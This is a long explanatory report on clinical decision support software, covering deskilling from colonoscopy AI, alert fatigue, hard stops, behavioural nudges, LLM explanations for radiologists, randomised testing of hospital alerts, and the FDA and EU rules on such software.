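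An earlier randomised trial found that this AI raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the original 28.4% to about 34%. Detection with the AI on was actually 25.3%, so something seems to have lowered it. The cause could have been a general loss of skill or attention, or a change in workload or in the patients.

Budzyń and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same numbers, which is that randomised trials exaggerate AI's benefit if using it makes doctors worse at working without it. This is because doctors in the comparison group often use AI with their other patients. Here, AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but detection had been higher than that before AI was introduced.

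The Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues is a better test of lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm. The experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Their final rate was higher than their initial rate mainly because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did only 56 of the 476 final examinations. Once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, there was no clear change (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

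For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after the AI's removal were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while theirs had stopped, so the Polish fall could be an effect that disappears once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. But the Norwegian measure excluded growths smaller than 5 mm, and the Polish doctors may have missed mainly small ones, since they found as many advanced adenomas as before.

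Even a real decline might not be bad for patients. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who leave part of a task to reliable software can turn their attention to other parts, such as inspecting blind spots. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails or misleads them. The argument is reasonable, but they go too far in saying that the Polish study shows this already happening, because the study didn't measure whether doctors did anything else better. In a reply, Budzyń and two colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

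Loss of skill would also change how much doctors should rely on software. If the clinician in the worked example came to correct only 30% of the software's errors instead of 60%, the software accuracy above which her review does harm would fall from 86% to 75%. But neither colonoscopy study measured how well doctors correct an AI's mistakes, which is a different skill from finding growths without AI.

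## Designing defaults, alerts and advice

Hospitals can change a screen much faster than they can change how doctors reason about what it shows. But a fix for one of these effects often makes another worse, and some well-meant redesigns have delayed treatment or possibly caused deaths.

### Choosing between a default and a forced choice

A default is most useful when one option suits nearly every patient. For the others, doctors may leave the wrong option in place. Requiring doctors to choose each time avoids this but adds work for every patient, and doctors will sometimes click the wrong answer.

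Suppose doctors correct half of the defaults that are wrong for the patient, and choose wrongly 2% of the time when the screen forces a choice. The number of wrong orders per 1,000 patients then depends on how many patients the default suits:

| Patients the default suits | Wrong orders with the default | Wrong orders with a forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 20 |
| 96% | 20 | 20 |
| 80% | 100 | 20 |

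When the default suits 96% of patients, a default and a forced choice do equally well, but the forced choices also take 83 minutes of doctors' time if each takes five seconds. This calculation gives all errors equal weight. If the default is a drug that could cause a fatal bleed, a forced choice may be better even when the drug suits 99% of patients.

The default can also depend on the patient. After its trial of preticked painkillers, UCSF left the box empty for patients with a recorded contraindication. This is probably the best option when the record is reliable. But the software still ticks the box for a patient with unrecorded kidney disease, and a doctor who knows that it checks for contraindications may look for them less carefully herself.

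### Removing, grading and rerouting alerts

The most direct way to reduce alert fatigue is to remove alerts that rarely matter. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019) note in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* that hospitals find this hard to justify because of safety concerns and pressure from patient-safety groups. Attempts to make alert rules more accurate have had mixed results.

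Interaction alerts seem to need attention first. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that prescribing improved in 6 of 7 studies of alerts about unusual doses and 9 of 11 studies of alerts based on laboratory results, but in only 5 of 10 studies of interaction alerts. These counts are a rough guide because they don't reflect the size of each improvement and most of the studies were weak. Across all types of alert, 89% of the non-randomised studies reported a benefit, compared with 62% of the randomised trials.

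Hospitals can also have too few useful alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician complained of needing six clicks to find one answer and wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back.

Grading alerts by severity should help doctors tell serious warnings from trivial ones, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Hussain and colleagues cite a study in which doctors complied more often with interaction alerts at a medical centre that graded them than at one that did not. In their own review of 39 articles, however, graded alerts did not appear to work better than others. Nor did alerts that offered a quick correction or required a reason for an override. Grading also can't help if the severity labels are unreliable.

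Sending alerts to pharmacists, who then advised the doctor, was the only change that appeared to help. Hussain and colleagues compared 22 studies that checked whether the prescription changed. On average, doctors accepted 39% of the advice when a pop-up interrupted them and 62% when it reached them in another way. Of the seven studies in the second group, four used pharmacists, two used faxes or letters, and one let doctors start the check themselves.

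The gap of 23 percentage points probably overstates the benefit. The studies took place in different hospitals, and the pharmacists' alerts covered areas such as antibiotics and doses for patients with kidney disease, where doctors may be more willing to take advice. Pharmacists also filter out weak alerts. If a pharmacist discards nine alerts and calls the doctor about the tenth, the doctor's acceptance rate will be high even though the software is no better. This filtering is useful, but it shifts the work of reviewing weak alerts to pharmacists, who may already have too many.

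Counting changed prescriptions also gives higher acceptance rates than counting clicks. In three studies that used both methods, the rate was about twice as high on average when researchers counted changed prescriptions. In one of these studies, it was 47% by that method and 18% by clicks. Some of those doctors would have changed the prescription anyway, so neither method isolates the effect of the alert.

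A non-interruptive alert doesn't break a doctor's concentration, but it is easy to miss. All four studies of such alerts in the 69-study review reported better prescribing, but none was randomised. Consultant360 describes a randomised trial in five Canadian care homes, where software produced reports on unsuitable drugs for staff to use at routine medication reviews. Staff stopped significantly more of these drugs when they had the reports. A report probably works well there because staff already have time set aside to read it. A report would be a poor way to warn about an order that could harm someone within the hour.

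### A hard stop that delayed treatment

A hard stop makes an alert impossible to ignore. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe the main trial of a hard stop, which they and colleagues published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic that the boy in San Francisco received. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

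The researchers randomised 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals in Philadelphia. In the control group, pharmacists phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, as was already normal practice. In the other group, the software blocked the second drug and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". Clinicians could get past the block by calling the pharmacy, or by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the second route for only seven alerts.

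A response counted as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57% of the 194 hard stops, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions when the control group would have seen one. The ten-minute limit may have missed changes that followed a pharmacist's call, so the true difference may be smaller. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though a difference remained at the end.

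The ethics board had questioned whether it was right to deny the control group the alert. It later ended the trial early because treatment was delayed or missed for four patients in the hard-stop group. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it to prevent infection. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. The researchers found no infection or clot caused by these failures.

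Four patients is a lot out of the 52 involved in hard stops. But the researchers did not check how many patients bled after receiving both drugs, so the trial can't show whether the alert did more harm than good. If the alert kept about 44% of the 52 patients off the combination, and one in 20 of those kept off it would otherwise have bled seriously, it prevented about one serious bleed.

The alert's wording may have contributed to the delays. Clinicians ordering warfarin saw an instruction to stop the antibiotic first, and the alert offered the pharmacy's help only to those who urgently needed the antibiotic. It had no clear instructions for adding warfarin when a patient needed both drugs.

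In HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*, Strom said that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously". He gave the example of blocking an order for isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman. The ISMP's catastrophic dose limit is similar. In both cases almost no patient could need the order, so blocking it rarely delays good treatment, whereas many patients urgently need warfarin or the antibiotic.

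### Kidney injury alerts and deaths

Doctors can close an ordinary pop-up, so it seems much safer than a hard stop. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up that alerted clinicians to a sudden decline in a patient's kidney function, which they often overlook. It linked to an order set for tests but did not recommend treatment for the individual patient. The trial randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island.

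The alert changed care slightly. Clinicians ordered an intravenous fluid drip within a day for 38.4% of patients with the alert and 34.8% without it, and recorded the kidney injury for 70% with the alert and 63% without it. But the alert did not improve the main outcome of worsening injury, dialysis or death within 14 days, which occurred in 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% without it (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

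Deaths within 14 days differed sharply between types of hospital:

| | With alert | Without alert | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| All six | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) | |

The alert may well have caused deaths at the non-teaching hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, the relative risk of death with the alert there was still 1.58 (1.08 to 2.31). In the two years before the trial, 8.6% of such patients at these hospitals had died, the same as in the group without the alert, so the difference comes from an unusually high death rate with the alert.

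The main reason for doubt is that Wilson and colleagues chose to compare teaching with non-teaching hospitals after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, so an analyst who looks for a pattern is likely to find one that seems striking. Their comparison gave a *P* value of 0.001, but the test planned in advance, of whether the effect on deaths varied across the six hospitals, gave a *P* value of 0.05, which is much weaker evidence.

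Nobody has found a mechanism either. Wilson and colleagues checked whether extra fluids, drugs, kidney consultations or the number of other alerts explained the deaths, but none did. They suggest that alerts may distract clinicians from more important work or push them to intervene unnecessarily. They call the finding hypothesis-generating and warn against attributing the deaths to the lack of teaching.

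Even if the extra deaths were due to chance, the case for this alert is poor. The software triggered it about 37 times per patient on average, including silent alerts logged for the comparison group, and patients did no better overall. Acute kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment, so a doctor alerted to it may have little to act on.

### Asking for a reason and showing what colleagues do

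Some prompts are meant to change doctors' motivation rather than give them new information. With an accountability prompt, doctors are asked to justify an order in writing. With a social norm prompt, they are shown what their colleagues do or approve of. Both should help most when doctors know the guideline but don't follow it.

In 2016 Meeker and colleagues published a trial of three measures to reduce needless antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections. According to EBSCO's *Behavioral Interventions Help Reduce Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescriptions for Acute Respiratory Infections*, the trial randomised 47 primary care practices with 248 clinicians in Boston and Los Angeles. The measures were a warning that suggested other treatments, a request for a written justification, and emails comparing clinicians with top performers. The emails reached clinicians outside the order screen.

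Two of the three interventions did significantly better than no intervention. MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that the prescribing rate fell from 23.2% to 5.2% with required justifications, from 19.9% to 3.7% with the emails, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group. Because the control group's rate fell by 11 percentage points, the justifications account for only about 7 points of their group's 18-point drop, and the emails for about 5 points of their group's 16-point drop.

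The success of justifications seems to conflict with the review by Hussain and colleagues, in which requiring a reason did not appear to help. The results may differ because of who reads the reason. An ordinary override box may accept any entry from a list, and a doctor can assume that nobody will read it.

In *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, Persell, Petito and colleagues used pop-ups that asked for a reason when a clinician ordered one of two tests that older patients often don't need. The answer went into the patient's chart, where other staff could see it. If the clinician wrote nothing, the chart showed "No justification given". The pop-ups also described possible harms, and one included a message that most of the health system's primary care clinicians rarely or never ordered the prostate cancer test for men over 75.

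The trial randomised 60 practices with 371 clinicians. Both groups received brief online education, and one also got the alerts for 18 months:

| | Effect on the annual rate per 100 patients (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Prostate cancer tests in men aged 76 or over | −8.7 (−10.2 to −7.1) |
| Urine tests without a recorded reason in women aged 65 or over | −5.5 (−7.0 to −3.6) |
| Overtreated diabetes in patients aged 75 or over | −1.4 (−2.9 to −0.03) |

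In the first result, the adjusted testing rate fell by 0.4 per 100 men with the alerts and rose by 8.2 with education alone, so the alerts seem to have prevented an increase rather than greatly reduced testing. The practices with alerts also started with higher testing rates because of an error in the randomisation, which makes the estimate less certain. Some of the fall in urine tests may reflect better records rather than fewer needless tests, since a clinician could keep a test from being counted as needless by recording a symptom.

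The diabetes alert did not require a justification, which might explain its smaller effect. Clinicians may also find it harder to change an established treatment than to skip a test. Among patients whose diabetes had been overtreated, poor blood sugar control became slightly more common with the alert, by 0.47 per 100 patients (0.04 to 1.20). Emergency care for high blood sugar did not increase, but the result suggests that discouraging overtreatment can cause undertreatment.

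### Prompting doctors to stop a drug

Stopping a long-term drug takes more effort than not ordering a test, because the doctor has to raise the subject and often reduce the dose gradually. *Impact of behavioral science-based electronic health record tools on deprescribing* (Lauffenburger, 2026) describes two trials, NUDGE-EHR and NUDGE-EHR-2, which tested prompts to stop or reduce sedatives and other risky drugs in older patients.

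The first trial began with 15 versions of an alert and a group with none. Eight doctors tried each version, and the researchers kept the five that seemed to work best. All five appeared when the doctor opened the chart for a visit, rather than when she ordered the drug. An alert during ordering may come too late, because a doctor renewing a prescription may already have agreed to it with the patient. In the interviews, however, hospital clinicians said they dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart. The difference may be that a family doctor starting a visit has more time to discuss a drug than a hospital doctor looking for a test result.

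The second trial randomised 201 primary care doctors to one of two prompts or usual care. The commitment prompt asked doctors to discuss the drug's risks at the first visit and encouraged them to stop or reduce it at the second. The booster prompt encouraged them to stop or reduce the drug at the first visit and was followed by a reminder four weeks later. Doctors stopped or reduced a drug for 36.8% of patients with the commitment prompt, 34.3% with the booster and 26.8% with usual care.

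The booster's effect is less certain. The Danish medical journal Ugeskriftet reports a relative risk of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.57). Neither prompt significantly reduced the total quantity of these drugs doctors prescribed. Lauffenburger suggests that doctors may have substituted one drug for another, or that the estimates were too imprecise to show a reduction.

In *Electronic Health Record Intervention and Deprescribing for Older Adults*, Lauffenburger, Sung and colleagues (2026) report that 3.9% of patients in the booster group died, compared with 1.8% with usual care (about 14 deaths versus seven) and 1.4% in the commitment group. A gap as large as the one between the booster and usual care groups would arise by chance about one time in 12. It doesn't show that the booster is dangerous, but anyone repeating the trial should count deaths carefully.

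### Why the back pain alerts failed

In its clinician arm, the 2026 Australian trial on low back pain tested a weaker kind of prompt, delivered through the electronic record. *Behavioural nudges to reduce low-value care for low back pain* describes three alerts that listed the proper reasons for a lower-back scan and suggested alternatives to opioids. The alerts appeared late in the decision, when a clinician ordered imaging or an opioid. The published summaries mention no required justification or comparison with colleagues.

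Patients received an unnecessary scan, an opioid on discharge or both in 39.4% of visits with the alerts and 35.0% without them (adjusted odds ratio 1.31, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 2.05). The trial included only eight emergency departments, so the interval is wide. Relative to the 35% rate without alerts, it is compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

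In the Australian Physiotherapy Association's *High-quality care for low back pain given a nudge*, Adrian Traeger, one of the researchers, said that doctors' fear of missing something was probably stronger than the prompts. About 98% of the patients had no serious disease, but missing a fracture or infection in the others could be disastrous. A justification prompt might not have helped much either, because "to rule out a fracture" is an easy reason to give. Doctors have less to fear when they stop prescribing antibiotics for colds.

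### Withholding, qualifying and explaining advice

Showing software advice only after the clinician has recorded her own view counters anchoring on the software. The experiments on timing showed that this can make her less likely to follow the advice, whether it is wrong or right. It makes most sense when she and the software are about equally accurate but make different errors. If the software is much more accurate, the delay mainly gives her her own answer to defend. The software should also finish its analysis before she enters her view, so that its advice can't simply repeat what she entered.

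A confidence display shows the clinician how likely the advice is to be right for this patient. Suppose software is right in 95% of its easy cases and 65% of its hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and the clinician is right in 75% of both. If she knows only the software's 80% average, her best policy is to follow it every time. If the screen also shows which cases are hard for the software, she can use her own judgment for those, and accuracy rises to 85%.

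The confidence figures help only if they are right. If the screen showed 95% for every case, her accuracy would return to 80%. If it showed high confidence for hard cases and low confidence for easy ones, she would follow the software where it was less accurate and overrule it where it was more accurate. Her accuracy would then fall to 70%, lower than if she ignored the software. There is little direct evidence from clinicians. The traffic lights in the second trial by Qazi and colleagues helped, but they also gave doctors a second opinion.

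Explanations should help if they let doctors check the reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomised 101 American radiologists to no AI or one of three kinds of GPT-4 advice, and gave each 20 cases. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2). A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, brought no clear benefit.

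The advice differed in accuracy as well as format. GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a brief answer, and 65% when it ranked five diagnoses, counting only the first. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from more accurate advice rather than better explanations. A cleaner test would show the same diagnoses with and without the reasoning.

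An explanation can also raise doctors' average accuracy simply by persuading them to follow advice more often, even if they get no better at spotting errors. In the dermatology trial of GPT-5, when exactly one of the doctor and the software was right at first, the software was right 78% of the time. If an explanation made doctors 10 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong, they would gain about eight correct answers per 100 such cases and lose about two.

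One of Spitzer's cases shows how a wrong answer can look well supported. A woman had a mass behind a blind eye and tumours in her liver and spine, all from a melanoma that began in the eye. GPT-4 gave the correct diagnosis in its step-by-step answer, but in its list it put a different cancer first and explained the mass in the eye as a possible secondary tumour. Both explanations relied on the same findings and sounded reasonable.

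An earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues showed that explanations can fail to protect doctors from bad advice. In the dermatology trial, doctors gave up correct answers far more often when a source seemed to support the software's wrong answer. A useful explanation therefore gives the doctor something to check independently, such as a measurement on the scan, and includes the evidence that would count against the diagnosis.

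### A worked design: renewing a sedative at 78

Suppose a 78-year-old woman has taken the sedative lorazepam every night for years and asks her doctor for another 90 tablets. Long-term users of such drugs have more falls and hospital admissions, but stopping suddenly can cause seizures. She fell last month, and a nurse recorded it in a note but not in the field for falls.

The first decision is when to show an alert. An alert for every older patient on long-term sedatives would appear often, so the practice might limit it to those with a recorded fall. Narrow rules can keep alerts infrequent. In the pilot described in *Development of high risk geriatric polypharmacy electronic clinical quality measures*, alerts for specific dangers, such as an NSAID in a patient with kidney disease, appeared less than twice a week per physician on average. Tundra Space's *Reducing High-Risk Geriatric Polypharmacy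 Via EHR Nudges R01 Trial* lists a larger trial of such prompts as active.

But the narrow rule misses this patient, and her doctor may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the renewal is safe. Suppose 100 renewals in the practice are harmful. The broad rule flags 90 of them, but it also produces so many false alerts that doctors act on only 40%. The narrow rule flags 60, and doctors act on 60%. The experiment by Lyell and colleagues gives a rough guide to how many of the unflagged harmful renewals doctors would catch on their own. The students in it caught about half of the dangerous orders without software, but only about a fifth when the software failed to flag them.

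| Harmful renewals caught | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| With an alert | 36 of 90 | 36 of 60 |
| Without an alert, if doctors rely on the software | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| Total | 38 | 44 |
| Total if doctors checked the rest as carefully as without software | 41 | 56 |

The narrow rule does better than the broad rule, but omission errors reduce its catches from 56 to 44. If doctors acted on only 45% of its alerts instead of 60%, it would catch 35, fewer than the broad rule. Removing alerts is therefore only worthwhile if doctors act on a noticeably larger share of those that remain.

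The practice can reduce the omission errors without adding pop-ups. The renewal screen can show what the software checked, for example "recorded falls only". A pharmacist can also review a monthly list of all older patients on long-term sedatives, which would include this woman. The doctor should know that the list is a second check, or she may leave the problem to the pharmacist.

An alert should appear at the start of a visit and suggest discussing the drug, and a second should follow at the next visit. Renewals between visits need a separate prompt on the order screen, although the doctor may be less willing to reconsider by then.

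The alert in *Rationale and design of the Novel Uses of adaptive Designs*, the plan for the first NUDGE-EHR trial, preselected both cancelling the order and opening an order set with gradual dose reductions. For this patient, the safer default is the gradual reduction alone. But a doctor could accept that default by habit for someone who takes lorazepam to prevent seizures, so the screen should make the doctor choose if the record mentions epilepsy. Hiding the old quantity of 90 tablets would avoid anchoring the doctor to it, but the doctor needs the current dose to plan a reduction.

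If the doctor continues the drug unchanged, the software can prompt for a reason and show it in the chart. The planned NUDGE-EHR alert let doctors write a reason or select "I accept the drug's risks". The second option might lead some doctors to stop a useful drug to protect themselves, so prompting for the clinical reason seems better. But a reason in the chart can become an anchor for the next doctor. "Could not tolerate a lower dose" may no longer be true in five years, so the entry should carry a date and the software should prompt for a reason again after a year.

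A language model could find the fall recorded in the nurse's note. The screen should show the fall immediately, with a link to the note, because withholding it would only make the doctor's first judgment worse. The screen can show the model's recommendation later, after she has decided whether to continue or reduce the drug.

A hard stop would be a mistake here. It would force her to reconsider, but if she couldn't reach a pharmacist, the patient might run out of tablets and suddenly stop taking them.

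## Testing and regulating decision support

The sedative design relies on guesses, such as how often doctors would act on each kind of alert. A hospital can measure this by running two versions of a screen at once and randomly assigning who sees which. Software companies do this routinely and call it A/B testing, but it is rare in hospitals.

### Randomising a live screen

A hospital testing decision support first has to decide whether to randomise patients or whole clinics. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) describes a programme at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, that completed ten randomised projects in its first year and cost less than $350,000 a year to run. The programme's first project compared two wordings of a flu vaccine alert. The record software could randomise patients but not nurses,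 so almost every nurse soon saw both wordings, which could hide some of the new wording's effect.

*Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of new wording for a vaccine alert shown to nurses. Nurses accepted the original alert only 2% of the time. Some wrongly believed they needed a doctor's signature to order the vaccine, so the new wording told them they didn't. The change made almost no difference over five weeks, with the alert appearing 23.1 times per patient per day, compared with 23.6 for the old wording.

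The team then found that when a nurse dismissed the alert, it came back the next time she filed her notes. They removed the dismiss button, so that nurses had to order the vaccine or give a reason for not ordering it. Later, the team turned the alert off in unsuitable places, such as the recovery room after surgery, and let nurses silence it for a while. The alert then appeared only 7.3 times per patient per day.

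The team did not randomise these later changes because it was confident they were improvements. But the vaccination rate at discharge was 90.8% during the trial, 87.7% after the first change and 89.0% after the second. These periods covered different parts of the flu season, so the redesign may not have caused the dip. A randomised comparison could have shown whether it did. NYU Langone's *Rapid Randomized Controlled Trial Lab*, which now lists 47 completed trials, credits work on the alert with raising vaccination. But it summarises a round in autumn 2023 as fewer alerts "with slightly lower vaccination rate?"

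A second experiment shows how easily a test can mislead. NYU randomised groups of clinics to three versions of an alert about helping patients stop smoking:

| Message | Alerts accepted before the test | Alerts accepted during the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling brings in revenue | 26% | 27% |
| Counselling is good care | 21% | 21% |
| Counselling is the institution's policy | 21% | 25% |

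The revenue message seems to work better than the good-care message, with an acceptance rate 6 percentage points higher, but the clinics that got it already had rates 5 or 6 points higher before the test. After allowing for differences between clinics, Austrian and colleagues found no significant difference between the messages in any of three rounds, but the estimates were very imprecise. If doctors accept 25% of alerts with the policy message, the rate with the revenue message could be from about 14% to 36%.

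Horwitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that the revenue message was the most effective and increased prescriptions for drugs that help people stop smoking. Both reports could be right, since one counted prescriptions and the other counted any accepted alert. But the team's early analyses used simple tests that ignored differences between clinics, so the 2019 result is doubtful.

### What to measure, and for how long

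NYU judged these alerts mainly by how often they appeared and how often clinicians accepted them. The software counts both automatically, but acceptance can rise while decisions get worse. Suppose a hospital shows 1,000 alerts in each of two versions, and 100 of each 1,000 are true:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts accepted | 100 | 300 |
| True alerts accepted | 50 | 55 |
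| False alerts accepted | 50 | 245 |

The new version triples acceptance, but it adds 195 wrong decisions and only five right ones. To detect this, experts would need to review a random sample of accepted and overridden alerts from each version, without knowing which version the clinician saw.

The hospital should also track harm to patients, even when a test is too small to show a benefit. NYU chose safety measures before launching each version. This matters even for an ordinary pop-up like the kidney injury alert, because more patients died with it than without it at two of the six hospitals.

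NYU's ethics board classified the programme's tests as low-risk quality improvement, and neither patients nor clinicians can opt out. That seems reasonable for rewording a vaccine reminder, but less so for a new alert about critically ill patients. Asking for consent doesn't have to make a test impractical. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* describes a trial at University College Hospital in London of an alert that suggested limiting fluids for certain patients. The trial handled consent, randomisation and outcomes through the electronic record and routine care.

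Most of NYU's alert tests lasted four or five weeks, which is too short to show what happens once clinicians get used to a screen. The hard stop in Philadelphia had its strongest effect early on, and radiologists later rejected far fewer of the blood clot AI's findings than they had at first.

A hospital can keep a small random group of clinics on the old version after launch and compare the groups again after six months and a year. It should also repeat the expert review, since a steady acceptance rate could hide a growing tendency to accept wrong advice. When the vendor changes the software substantially, the hospital needs to test it again, because clinicians may trust the new version based on the old one's record.

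### What 106 trials left out

Randomised trials of decision support are fairly common, but they often omit information that another hospital would need. *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS) trials* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 trials of decision support built into electronic records. Ninety-six tested alerts, but only 14 measured alert fatigue or asked users about it. Only six trials mentioned whether the site was already running other decision support.

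The number of existing alerts could change a trial's result. Ancker and colleagues found a 30% lower acceptance rate for each additional reminder per visit. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an alert accepted 20% of the time at one hospital would be accepted about 7% of the time at a hospital with three more reminders per visit. A new alert may also make doctors less responsive to the existing ones, and a trial that follows only the new alert would not measure this effect.

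The main outcome was positive in 65 of the 106 trials, but it included a clinical measure in only 46. The others measured only what clinicians did, such as placing an order. In 47 trials the hospital added something besides the software, such as staff training, which may explain part of the benefit. Only three trials reported monitoring the software's performance during use. Some researchers may have monitored it without reporting it, but readers can't tell whether the alerts in those trials kept working as intended.

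### The four conditions in American law

American hospitals carry much of the responsibility for testing, because federal law exempts many kinds of decision support from regulation as medical devices. The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains it in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software is exempt if it meets all four of these conditions:

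1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
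4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

An AI that reads mammograms fails the first condition, so it is a device. Software that gives treatment advice directly to patients fails the third. The FDA lists drug-interaction warnings, order sets and reminders among the functions that can meet the first three, so they are exempt if clinicians can also review the basis for their recommendations. None of the conditions covers who paid for the advice, so sponsored alerts need a separate safeguard, such as the outside review that prosecutors required of Practice Fusion.

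The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating who the software is for, what information it uses, how they built and tested it, and what is unknown about the patient. In one of its examples, a program that ranks cancer drugs is exempt if it gives doctors the full reports of the studies behind the ranking and identifies those that best match the patient. In another, a similar program for depression is a device because it does neither.

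### What changed in January 2026

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA required software to offer a list of options and treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics thought this gave too much weight to the plural "recommendations" in the statute.

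On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued a new version. The FDA still considers software that gives a single recommendation to fail the third condition, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is software that suggests a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

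The revision also moved the restriction on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth. The FDA argues that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. An alarm for sepsis or stroke therefore remains a device, as does software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. Software that predicts longer-term risk from the same information, however, may not face enforcement.

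National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) pointed out that some of the old wording about urgency remained under the third condition. The FDA removed that wording in a corrected version on 29 January. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) reports that the FDA also dropped its discussion of automation bias, but the corrected text still includes that discussion under the fourth condition.

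There is a good case for allowing single recommendations. If only one treatment is appropriate, adding others gives doctors worse options without giving them any better reasons. Longer menus can also change what doctors choose, as the experiments on extra painkillers showed. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb worried that developers would limit their software's capabilities to avoid costly regulation.

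The software may be wrong that only one option is appropriate. Suppose a longer list would lead doctors to the right answer in 30% of the cases where a single recommendation is wrong, but away from it in 2% of the cases where it is right. If the software is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, the list corrects 15 decisions and causes 19 errors. If it is right in only 900, the list corrects 30 and causes 18. On these figures, a single recommendation leads to fewer errors only if the software is right at least 94% of the time. But the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", and developers who qualify for the new policy don't need FDA clearance before selling their software.

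### Does access to the reasons lead to independent review?

The fourth condition is a safeguard only if clinicians open the information it makes available, understand it, and are willing to reach a different conclusion from the software's. The experiments described earlier give reason to doubt that they usually do. The Australian students often followed false alerts despite having a drug reference on the same screen, and doctors in the dermatology trial often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the software's wrong one.

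Some explanations improve clinicians' accuracy. But the condition is about what the developer intends to make possible, so software could meet it even if most doctors never looked at its reasons. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". A better test would include cases in which the software is wrong, and compare how often clinicians reach the right answer with and without it.

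The FDA's treatment of urgent decisions also relies on the claim that "automation bias increases because there is not sufficient time" to consider other information. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by the law firm Cooley, objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 aeronautics paper, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time.

The citation is weak, but the paper's age matters little because later experiments also found that wrong software advice misleads clinicians. There is much less evidence that urgency makes this worse. Time pressure made the pathologists' harmful switches more severe but not more common, and interruptions had no significant effect on the Australian students.

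The FDA could defend its rule without claiming that urgency increases automation bias. A doctor with only seconds to act can't review a study, whatever her biases, and a wrong decision in an emergency may be impossible to reverse. But the same reasoning applies to many non-emergency alerts. At Duke's hospitals, the median pop-up stayed open for 2.4 seconds, which is hardly enough time to review the basis for an alert.

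### Automation bias in European law

The European Union's AI Act refers to automation bias by name. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it.

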